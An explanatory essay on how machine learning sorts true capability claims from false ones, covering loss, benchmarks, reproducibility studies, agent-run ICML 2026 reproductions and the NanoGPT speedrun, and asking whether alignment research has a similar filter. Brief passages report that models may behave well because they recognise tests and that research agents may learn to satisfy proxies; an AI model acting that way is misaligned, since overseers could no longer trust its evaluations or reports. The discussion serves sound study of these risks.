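# How machine learning sorts true capabilities claims from false ones, and whether alignment research has a comparable filter

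## Two ways to check a claim about AI capabilities

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field publish thousands of papers a year, and a typical paper proposes a method and reports that it beats an older one. Other researchers often can't reproduce the result, yet AI models have kept improving. One explanation is that people stop using methods that don't work for them, so the field as a whole sorts good methods from bad whether or not anyone checks the individual papers. Whether this explanation holds matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, because they disagree about whether their own field has anything similar.

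### Training and loss

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set the weights in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text. In pretraining, they run the text through the model and, wherever it predicts badly, adjust the weights so that it would have predicted slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on chosen examples and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and rewards make it more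 likely to produce ones like the good ones. The rewards may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Loss is the usual measure of how pretraining is going. Developers hold back some text that the model never trains on, run the model over it, and note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all those tokens:

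L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows exactly how low the loss can go. Perplexity, a common term in this literature, is the same measurement on another scale (e raised to the power L). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by the AI company OpenAI, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave figures for the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models less than 0.8. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 45%. With that seemingly modest increase, models went from holding a conversation to doing original mathematics.

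In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a news report on Kaplan's figures, the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of around 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on the broad capability index that Anthropic uses internally. So a claim that a method "makes models better" needs to specify the measure.

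### Benchmarks, baselines and ablations

The other common measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Benchmarks are closer than loss to what users want, but they are easier to misread. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to the scores that companies publish at launches, points out that a score depends on the model's settings, the code around it and the scoring method, as well as the model itself. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination as one reason test results often fail to predict how a system performs in real use.

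A result means little without a baseline, the existing method that a researcher compares the new one with, and a careless baseline makes almost any method look good. An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes one component and holds the rest fixed, so that any difference in the result comes from that component. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) cites a case from metric learning, which teaches models to judge how alike two things are. Researchers had changed several things at once compared with their baselines, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and then credited the gain to the new metric-learning technique, so the reported effects were misleadingly large. Someone could rerun all of those experiments and get the published numbers without discovering the error.

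Teams that train models for use have a practical reason to test claims strictly. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building a small open model, sets the rule of never changing anything without first testing that the change helps. The team starts from a design that already works and tests one promising change against it. If the change helps, it becomes part of the baseline for the next test. Intuition is a poor substitute for these tests. For example, training small models on scientific papers can make them worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text.

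### From idea to paper to use

A new method usually begins as a hunch that somebody tests on a small model, because small runs take little compute. If the result beats the baseline, the researcher writes it up and submits it to a conference, where a few reviewers read the paper but seldom run anything themselves. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a conference track for refutations, argues that conferences accept flawed work, sometimes give it awards, and offer little formal recourse to anyone who later finds the flaw. By then a new method's paper is usually online, often with its code, and anyone who wants the method's benefit can try it.

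Some of those people are planning much larger models. They can't afford to test every idea at full size, so they test ideas on small models first and then on bigger ones. Many ideas fail at this stage, or at least can. Hugging Face found that promising results from small-scale ablations sometimes did not hold at larger scale, and it remarks that published reports show only what worked. A method that passes these tests goes into a finished model, which other teams then build on. The Chinese company Qwen based its first models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and the makers of Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3.

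A claim about AI capabilities can be checked in two ways. Paper-level verification checks one published result by reviewing it, rerunning its code or repeating the experiment. Field-level selection sorts methods by what many independent users keep or drop, without anyone certifying each paper. In the essay *Confidence in Science*, Dallas Card describes something close to field-level selection and calls it "replication-via-use". Card thinks that the wide adoption of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, did more to show its value than papers replicating particular experiments. But Card also doubts that the process is coordinated. Most people who try new methods have little reason to publish a failure, so much of what they learn remains folk wisdom.

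### One claim, checked both ways

Suppose a paper claims that a change to the optimizer cuts the compute needed for training by 20%. (The claim and the numbers below are invented.) On a model with 100 million weights, the original optimizer takes 1,000 chip-hours to reach a certain loss, and the modified one takes 800.

A second team downloads the code, runs it, and gets 805 chip-hours, so the experiment can be repeated. A third team writes its own version from scratch and notices that the original researchers tuned their own method but left the baseline on its default settings. With equal tuning, the baseline needs 840 chip-hours, so the real saving is about 5%. The published conclusion is wrong, though the method does save some computation. Neither team can afford to train a model a thousand times larger, so neither knows whether the saving would hold at that scale.

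People often confuse whether an experiment can be rerun, whether its conclusion is true, and whether the method helps at the scale where anyone would use it. A "yes" to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, and the standard terms are of limited help in separating them. Raff and colleagues use "reproducibility" for a different team getting the result with the original code and data, and "replicability" for getting it with different code or data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, uses "replicable" more narrowly, for work that holds up on different data, and "robust" for work that holds up under a different analysis. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) distinguishes technical, statistical and conceptual replicability, depending on whether the conditions of the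 repeat are technically, statistically or only conceptually identical. These schemes mostly divide up the questions about rerunning and truth. None has a term for whether a method helps at scale, the question that matters most to a company about to spend a hundred million dollars.

Other teams can also check the same claim by trying the change themselves. In this example, a few hundred teams see the paper and forty try the change in their own training code, each with its own data and baseline. Thirty see no difference and remove it, mostly without telling anyone. Ten keep it, including one at a large laboratory, which tests the change at ten and then a hundred times the original size. The saving stays near 5%, so the laboratory uses the change in its next big model, saving about $5 million of a $100 million training cost. Competitors hear about the change and copy it, and three years later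 it is the default in common training software.

In all that time nobody has corrected the 20% in the paper's abstract, and a student who reads it will believe the wrong number. If the saving had vanished at the larger size, the laboratory would have dropped the method and the paper would look the same. Paper-level verification checks whether a statement is true, whereas field-level selection determines which methods people use. Selection can go well while the literature stays full of errors. It can also go badly, since users may keep a useless change that does no harm (a false positive) or throw out a good one because their first attempt had a bug (a false negative).

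### Capabilities claims and alignment claims

The 20% claim is a capabilities claim, meaning a claim that a method makes models perform better or cost less to train or run. An alignment claim is a claim that a method makes models behave as intended or reveals whether they do, for example that a certain kind of training stops a model from falsely telling users it has finished a task.

Alignment claims come with numbers too. IT之家 reports Anthropic's scores on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, which fall from 3.19 for the small model Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. This could mean that larger models behave better, but Kaplan warned that models have also become more aware of when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test would also get a good score. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters,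 and so are loss and benchmarks. Much of the disagreement is about how far each proxy can drift from its target and who would notice.

Many methods count as both alignment and capabilities work. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, for example, makes a model follow instructions, which is what its developers intend and also makes the model worth paying for. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, concedes that the distinction is blurry and suggests that it refers to the difference between getting what you can measure and getting what you want. Companies rely on the distinction anyway. Anthropic's policy is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, but alignment, security and safety work are exempt.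 *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical commentary on the policy, objects that the company decides for itself which work falls into each category.

### The dispute

One side cites the irreproducible papers as evidence that capabilities research is about as hard to verify as alignment research, and concludes that alignment's difficulties are ordinary. The other side replies that capabilities research never depended on its papers, because the field does the verifying, and that alignment research has no comparable process. This exchange is a reconstruction, and most writers argue only part of it. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* comes nearest to the first position. It argues that machine learning researchers fool themselves easily, for example by training on test data or choosing a benchmark that flatters their method, and that the question to ask is "which line went up". Yet it also grants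 that feedback is tighter there than in most fields, and that the only ultimate measure of a technique is whether other people use it or build on it, which is close to the second side's premise that the field does the verifying. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds support for the second position. It argues that a good capabilities idea eventually shows up in benchmark performance, whereas nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the weights. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* falls somewhere between the two. It holds that much empirical alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but that other kinds of alignment work may be especially hard to judge.

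The question has become practical because AI companies are handing research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. Anthropic estimates that since August 2026 its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and has taken some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A leading plan for keeping very powerful AI safe is to have such agents do a growing share of alignment research, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could go wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which competent judges may disagree. Errors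 in these tasks could pass unnoticed into an overall judgement that a model is safe, and the developers might find out only after deploying it. In capabilities research, they write, the properties researchers aim for are generally easy to measure, so mistakes tend to be noticed.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* expects capabilities research and safety research to face much the same problem. Nobody can train an automated researcher by waiting for the next frontier training run (the very expensive training of a state-of-the-art model) to see whether its ideas worked. Companies will therefore have to use quicker proxies for good research in capabilities too, with the usual risk that agents learn to satisfy the proxy instead of doing good research. This gives companies a commercial reason to find better ways of training agents to do good research, and the essay argues that there is a good chance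 these methods would also work for safety.

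## How often published results survive a repeat

Both sides of the dispute accept that researchers often fail to repeat someone else's published result. Estimates of the success rate range from about 8% to 86%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how long the researchers kept trying and how much of a paper they had to reproduce to count it as a success.

### Rebuilding papers by hand

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reimplement the methods of 255 papers, dated 1984 to 2017, without looking at the original code. A paper passed if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. A smaller effect could still count as confirmation, such as a 300-fold speed-up where the paper had reported 700-fold. In total, 162 papers (63.5%) passed.

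Clear writing had the strongest link with success. Raff reproduced every paper that could be implemented after a single reading. Raff also sent authors questions about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. Raff had access to a computing cluster but never managed to reproduce a paper that needed one, a gap that matters because the most important results now come from clusters. Raff kept no record of why each attempt failed, but remembered missing steps, ambiguous notation and unstated settings, and rarely suspected that a result was false. The year of publication made no difference, so if there is a reproducibility crisis, it may have been going on for decades.

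All of these results come from one person's attempts. Raff picked the papers out of interest, many of them for a software library, and some described standard methods that lecture notes already explained. For this reason, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think Raff's 63.5% is probably too high. They instead took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and used the original authors' code where they could find it. Eight papers needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get, and the team spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22. Of those, six reproduced fully, five reproduced partly, and six failed. The remaining five gave no result because the team could not complete a single experiment.

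Sharing code made a large difference. Six of the seven papers that shared both code and data reproduced at least partly (86%), compared with five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). Even messy or incomplete code helped, probably because it clarified details the text left open. More than half of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously.

Later work builds on these two percentages, but they are uncertain. Both include partial successes, which required only one matching experiment. If only full successes count, the figures drop to five of seven papers with code and data and one of 15 with data alone. The team also did not get through all the experiments in any of the papers that shared code. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals for the original percentages are wide, running from roughly 49% to 97% for code and data and from 15% to 58% for data alone.

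### A trend inferred from documentation

Nobody can rebuild ten thousand papers a year by hand. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, covering 2014 to 2024, and note what each one documented. About 92% of the papers were empirical. Among those, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The team then converted sharing into an estimated reproducibility rate, using the two percentages from Gundersen's study:

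estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with open code and data) + 0.33 × (share with open data only)

This gives about 28% for 2014 (0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57%) and about 64% for 2024 (0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%).

So the reported rise from 28% to 64% comes entirely from increased sharing, because the formula multiplies rates of sharing by two constants. Coakley and colleagues reran nothing, and they call the estimate "highly uncertain". It is good evidence that authors now publish far more of what a repeat would need, but it can't show that a larger fraction of results would hold up. The formula assumes that a paper with open code in 2024 is as reproducible as one of seven highly cited papers from a decade earlier. That could easily be wrong, since the few people who shared code then may have been unusually careful, and nearly everyone shares it now. If only full successes count, the same formula gives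 about 12% for 2014 and 48% for 2024, which is still an increase but leaves less than half of papers reproducible.

To judge whether a paper had open code, the model only checked whether it mentioned a link. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to audit the code for 100 randomly chosen papers. Of these, 87 had released code, but in only eight did the agent find code that produced every result it traced. It listed 609 discrepancies, mostly missing pieces and mismatches between what a paper described and what its code did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of them and judged that the agent was wrong about 1.7% of those. A repeat can still succeed with incomplete code, as Gundersen and colleagues found, but these gaps mean that a link gives only weak assurance that it will.

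The conferences seem to have contributed little to the improvement. From 2019 on, several asked authors to fill in reproducibility checklists. Coakley and colleagues compared the trends before and after and found no sign that the checklists had sped up the improvement.

### The ICML 2026 reproductions

Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv organised a much larger test, this time with reruns. It ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants chose papers from that year's ICML, one of the field's main conferences, and had coding agents try to reproduce the results. Each agent's experiments went into a public logbook, which an automated judge graded claim by claim.

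Plushcap's summary of Abid's Hugging Face post, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives the totals. In 19 days, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, covering 35,908 extracted claims. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Agents fully reproduced 266 papers, about 12%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

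A paper with several claims can fall into both the 51% and the 23%, or into neither. When a claim ended without a clear verdict, it was often because the agents lacked materials or had tested only a small version of the experiment.

The real errors included a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that didn't match the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by filler tokens. The organisers contacted authors, who confirmed several of the errors and began making corrections. But later review showed that some of the supposed falsifications were wrong.

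In a reply to a post by ProCreations, the provisional runner-up, another user re-counted the verdicts in the event's public data and found 405 claims, spread over 240 papers, that had both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. One was a mathematical corollary about a range of values of a parameter α. ProCreations's agent tested it at the end of the range, α = 2/3, and found that it failed. Another participant's agent tested four values inside the range, where it held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The same AI judge accepted both logbooks because it graded each on the evidence it contained. The user concluded that a verdict describes the logbook rather than the paper.

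The scoring was a sensible way to reward effort, but it also gave participants a reason to prefer a definite answer. A falsified claim earned two points, the same as a verified one, while an inconclusive one earned nothing. Of ProCreations's 267 falsifications, 142 concerned claims that another participant's agent had verified. Participants also chose which papers to check. For all these reasons, the 23% and 51% figures can't be used to estimate how many ICML papers contain an error or how many are sound.

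A stricter test that July produced worse results. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes how SAI, a group co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, examined all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions. It completed reproductions of 105. In 34 of those papers it confirmed more than 40% of the claims, and in only eight did it confirm more than 80%. Those eight papers are the 8% at the bottom of the range. ICML's talks were the most selective group of papers in any of these studies, so prestige evidently does little to ensure that a paper's claims can be reproduced.

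### Why "not reproduced" differs from "false"

In most failed repeats, the second team hasn't done the same experiment, so the failure isn't strong evidence against the claim. SAI's failures included code that wouldn't run, missing files, broken software dependencies and public models that had since gone offline. When an agent meets one of these obstacles, the failure shows that the paper is badly documented or out of date, but very little about whether the method works.

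Limited money produces the same ambiguity. SAI put the median cost of fully reproducing one paper at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, according to its announcement, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Its guide for agents, also titled *Reproducing ICML 2026*, asked for a substantial experiment wherever feasible. Otherwise, an agent could run a reduced version, which it had to label "toy" and not present as a full reproduction. Agents had to try even when a paper's authors had released no code, data or trained model.

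Suppose a paper reports that a training method helps models with ten billion weights, and an agent tests it on a model with ten million and sees no gain. The effect may only appear in large models, the agent may have chosen poor settings, or the paper may be wrong. A gain in the small model would also be ambiguous. A toy test therefore settles almost nothing about a claim about scale, though it can expose a bug or refute a theorem with a single counterexample.

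Another reason for caution is that some reproductions take a long time. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) calculated how long 90 of the successful earlier attempts had taken. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, measured in calendar time rather than time spent working. The longest effort in the original study took four and a half years. Raff therefore borrowed a method from medicine that treats the survival time of a patient still alive at the end of a trial as unknown, not infinite. Similarly, the reproduction time of a paper that nobody has reproduced yet is still unknown. A limit of 40 hours or 19 days will therefore always count some slow successes as failures.

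Reproduction rates can understate how many published results are true, but they can also overstate how many published improvements are real, which may be the worse problem for anyone who wants to know which methods are better. Raff cites a study by Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach of 18 papers on neural recommendation systems, which suggest products or films to users. The researchers could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. In six of those seven, a properly tuned older method beat the new one. A survey like Raff's could still have counted those six papers as reproducible.

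### Correcting the record

Journal editors can attach a correction to an article shown to be wrong, or force its retraction. The big machine learning conferences generally can do neither, according to *Position*, the 2025 proposal for a refutations track. The decision stays with a paper's authors, who rarely withdraw it even after admitting a mistake.

The 2014 paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible, but readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from around the internet. Gundersen and colleagues, whose sample included the paper, spent their 40 hours on it without completing any of its three experiments. They recorded "no result", the same entry that a sound but badly described paper would get.

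Critics have other outlets, but none has much influence. The ICLR conference allows public comments, and *Position* describes how its own lead author used them to show that a submission had suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair rejected the submission but was overruled, and the paper received a special distinction. Another researcher found that a new optimizer had outperformed a badly tuned baseline, and reported this only on Twitter because publishing it would have earned no credit. *Position* acknowledges that such stories probably have another side and that there is hardly any peer-reviewed evidence on the subject.

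The proposed track would review refutations as strictly as ordinary papers, give them similar prestige and link each one to the work it criticises. The original authors would have a role in the review. The researchers proposing the track wrote a sample critique of an ICLR 2025 paper on min-p sampling, a rule for choosing a model's next token.

One objection is that formal correction is unnecessary because important refutations already get into the main conferences, and one that questioned years of progress in reinforcement learning even won an award. *Position* replies that this refutation re-examined more than 16 prominent papers, some of them six years old, and that the field had by then wasted a lot of work. A stronger objection is that formal correction is unimportant because the field as a whole selects which results to build on. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*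 (2022), another paper by Raff, gives this some support. It found that citations were either positively correlated with successful replication or unrelated to it, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that irreproducible work gets cited more. But citations would also be unrelated to replication if readers couldn't tell good papers from bad, and people cite plenty of methods that they never use.

Some papers in a refutations track would themselves be wrong. The critics of one defence against adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model) first reported that it wasn't robust, then found mistakes in their own experiments and revised their claims. Now that agents can produce thousands of logbooks in under three weeks, checking refutations could become as much work as checking papers. Still, informal corrections only reach people who hear the gossip. According to *Position*, missing these corrections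 mostly harms junior researchers, who may spend months trying to build on a result from a famous laboratory and then blame themselves when it doesn't work.

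## The case that the field verifies what papers do not

The argument that field-level selection works, whatever the state of the papers, has several steps, and its defenders tend to argue for one or two of them at a time. Put together, in a reconstruction, the steps are:

1. A capabilities paper claims a gain that anyone can measure, such as reaching the same loss with less compute.
2. Other people stand to make or lose money depending on whether the gain is real.
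3. They can test the claim safely and repeatedly, because a failed training run costs only time and computing power.
4. When a method fails their tests, they stop using it.
5. So the methods still in use after several rounds of testing mostly work, even if most papers are wrong.

The conclusion depends on users noticing failures. They will drop a method the same day it ruins a training run, but they may keep a useless one for years if keeping it has no drawback.

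### A graveyard of optimizers

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new optimizer and closed with a discussion of what should count as evidence for one. In that discussion, Keller Jordan calls the research literature mostly a "graveyard of dead optimizers". Their inventors claimed that these optimizers beat AdamW, the standard one, often by huge margins, but the community never adopted them.

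Jordan infers that the methods didn't work, rather than that the industry overlooked good ones. Companies spend billions of dollars on training and want to spend less, so it would be odd for all of them to ignore a method that saved money. Jordan also looked closely at individual papers and found that the most common fault was an AdamW baseline with poorly chosen settings.

The argument from money is weaker than the evidence from the papers, as Muon's own history shows. For each matrix of weights, an optimizer computes a matrix of proposed changes, G. Linear algebra allows G to be written as USVᵀ, where the numbers in S give the strength of the change in each of several independent directions. In language models a few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces G with an approximation of UVᵀ, which makes all the directions about equally strong. Its inventors speculate that this gives more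 weight to rare directions that matter for learning. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be too slow, so Muon scales G down and then repeats a cheaper calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Carlson and colleagues had already tried evening out the directions in 2015, and Tuddenham and colleagues proposed something close to Muon in 2022. But in the 2022 paper's best set-up, a well-tuned older optimizer beat their method, and Jordan and colleagues suggest that this may be why nobody had cited the paper. Muon does the steps in a different order and uses the faster approximation. So when companies ignore a method, it is fair to conclude that the published version gave them no gain they could use. That doesn't show the idea was bad, since a modest change may make it valuable.

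### How a speedrun replaces trust

Jordan proposes that researchers demand, whenever possible, that a new training method first succeed in a competitive training task, a public contest to reach a fixed result in the least time. The main example is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan hosts. Its repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, defines the task as training a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 or lower on held-out web text. A model with a loss of 3.28 typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−3.28, or about 3.8%. The target matches the loss of a 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights.

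Contestants may change almost anything, including the architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code, but not the stream of training or test text. Results vary from run to run, so a contestant normally has to submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. Each record comes with its training script, which the next contestant can start from. Andrej Karpathy's original program took 45 minutes in May 2024. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast.

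In this contest the baseline is the previous record, so a contestant can't choose a weak one. If many people have competed, somebody has probably tuned it well. Even if nobody has, a rival can later expose a mistaken claim. Suppose the record is 180 seconds. A contestant adds a new component and also finds a better learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The time falls to 175 seconds, and the contestant credits the component, which actually only adds 1% to the running time. In a paper this error could last for years. In the contest, a rival can delete the component, keep the new learning rate, finish in about 173 seconds and take the record.

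Contestants do set records by removing things. In September 2025 one of them dropped the model's first MLP layer, a standard building block. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, another record holder's account, reports that this layer had mattered less than the other MLP layers in an ablation. Without it, training needed a few more steps but still finished sooner. In April 2025 a contestant set a record on a second track, which uses a model nearly three times as large, after removing a low-precision output layer that had been part of a record on the smaller model's track three months earlier. That entry also made several other changes, so the gain from the removal alone isn't clear.

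Muon was first used in the contest in October 2024 and, by Jordan's figures, made training 35% faster. The next 12 records, set by seven different researchers, all used it. Each Muon step takes longer than an AdamW step, so if any settings let AdamW make as much progress per token, someone could set a record by switching back to AdamW. Jordan therefore argues that readers don't have to take Jordan's word for the result if they accept that some contestants know how to tune AdamW and want a record.

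This argument is strong for small language models, but it depends less on a well-tuned baseline than the essay implies. Before Muon, only Jordan had beaten Karpathy's original record, and only once. The better evidence is that nobody brought AdamW back afterwards, though this evidence weakens with time. Contestants kept each later change because it worked with Muon, so anyone returning to AdamW might have to retune everything else.

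Useless components also get deleted only if someone tries removing them. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents made about 10,000 runs on a track where only the optimizer and related settings could change. The agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When the company organised a thorough round of removals, its best entry improved by about 20 steps, to 2,930, because some of the components had been doing harm. That track counts training steps instead of time, so a rival gains nothing by deleting a component that does nothing.

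Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, reran the human speedrun records on their own cluster and got almost exactly the same times. Each record is a single script that finishes in minutes and has one time to match, so most of the obstacles to reproducing ordinary papers are absent.

One contestant even caught a mistake by the host, Jordan. Entries that only speed up the code don't need statistical tests, since in theory they leave the model's learning unchanged, but the holder of the 24th record ran the tests anyway. The 23rd and 24th records, and probably the 22nd and 25th, turned out to average a loss of 3.281, just over the limit. Jordan concluded that the likely cause was a change Jordan had made while retiming an earlier record, and let all four records stand.

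Contestants don't need credentials either. The record holder who wrote *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* worked outside AI and had spent about six months looking at language models as a hobby, yet came up with most of the changes it describes. A conference reviewer might reasonably have doubted claims from someone with that background, but the other contestants could check them by running the code.

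### What a short run on a small model can't show

Jordan's essay left open whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion weights trained on more than a trillion tokens, whether engineers could spread its calculations efficiently over a large cluster, and whether it would help in post-training as well as pretraining. The speedrun can't test any of these. By late 2025 its record run used only 0.73 billion tokens, and it includes no post-training.

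Jordan and colleagues tested Muon on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose how a passage continues, took 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 with AdamW. Other teams have since used Muon on much larger models, but the contest itself could not provide that evidence. *Modded-NanoGPT* says the objection "it won't scale" is impossible to refute fully, since there is always a larger size to try. It also says some of the tricks in the records will probably fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

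*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the speedrun's record history, reports that gains are slightly larger in the smaller models and that some may come from hacks that work only at one size. A contest on small models can also reject a method that helps only large ones, and contestants would then have no reason to revisit it. The analysis cites earlier work that found new algorithms bring increasing savings as models grow.

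The contest fixes the training text, which rules out other improvements. In January 2025, one contestant changed the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99. The gain was real, but the run broke the rules, so the repository lists it separately. Because the text is fixed, the contest also can't test claims that better training data produces better models.

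Researchers can set up similar contests for other kinds of model. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes one for models that make predictions from tables, where the record has fallen from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. But the organisers of any such contest first have to agree on a target number worth reaching.

### What three imperfect tests can do together

None of the tests that a method faces on its way into a large model needs to be very reliable. Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, going through three stages. (All the rates here are invented.)

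| Stage | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | True claims left | False claims left | Share of remaining claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | – | – | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Small trials by other researchers | 80% | 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Larger tests by a company | 80% | 5% | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| A frontier training run | 90% | 5% | 57.6 | 0.45 | 99% |

About 58 true claims and fewer than one false claim survive. A reader who trusted a random paper would be wrong nine times out of ten, but would almost always be right by copying only what the big companies use.

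The calculation assumes that the stages err independently, so a false claim that passes one stage is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the next. In practice, different teams often use the same benchmarks, baselines and even code. In the worst case with these error rates, the same 5% of false claims would pass all three stages. That would leave 45 false claims instead of fewer than one, and if true claims still passed at the rates in the table, only 56% of the surviving claims would be true. The argument therefore depends at least as much on the tests differing from one another as on each test being good.

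The three stages also filter out 42 of the 100 true claims. If two groups independently put every claim through all three, about 82 of the true claims would pass with at least one group, and so would about one false claim. Muon's central idea got a second chance in a similar way. After earlier versions failed to catch on, Muon's inventors reached the idea through work on a different optimizer, Shampoo.

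### Selection can also favour bad methods

The idea that science works by selection is much older than these contests. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) names Donald Campbell, Karl Popper and David Hull as philosophers who discussed how theories evolve through variation and selective retention. Machine learning adds unusually fast and cheap testing.

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits the field's progress to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share their data, share code that others can run at once, and compete on public leaderboards. A leaderboard reduces a contribution to a single number, which others can reproduce within minutes and then try to beat. Donoho thinks that other techniques would have improved much as deep learning did, given equal investment and the same habits, though nobody can test this. Benjamin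 Recht, whose reply to Donoho is listed in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), also stresses competition. *Modded-NanoGPT* quotes him as saying that "Artificial intelligence advances by inventing games and gloating to goad others to play."

Donoho does not think that contests are enough by themselves. Entrants in the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest that ended in 2009, shared little code. When entrants keep their code private, the winning method may be a set of random tweaks that came out ahead by luck, and other researchers can't examine it. Easy adoption can also mislead researchers. Donoho watched Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, become practically compulsory in its field within a few meetings. After studying some of its competitors, he decided that it had spread because it was easy to adopt and made attractive plots, almost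 regardless of its other merits.

Smaldino and McElreath go further and argue that selection can make research steadily worse. They simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, of which 10% were true. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of detecting a true effect, and puts in an effort e between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and its chance of starting a new study in each round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, because careful work takes longer. With W = 0.8 and e = 75, the false-positive rate is 5%, and the laboratory has about an 8% chance per round of getting a positive result on a new hypothesis. If effort drops to 1, the false-positive rate rises to 67%. Now the chance of a positive result is 68% per round, although 88% of those results are false.

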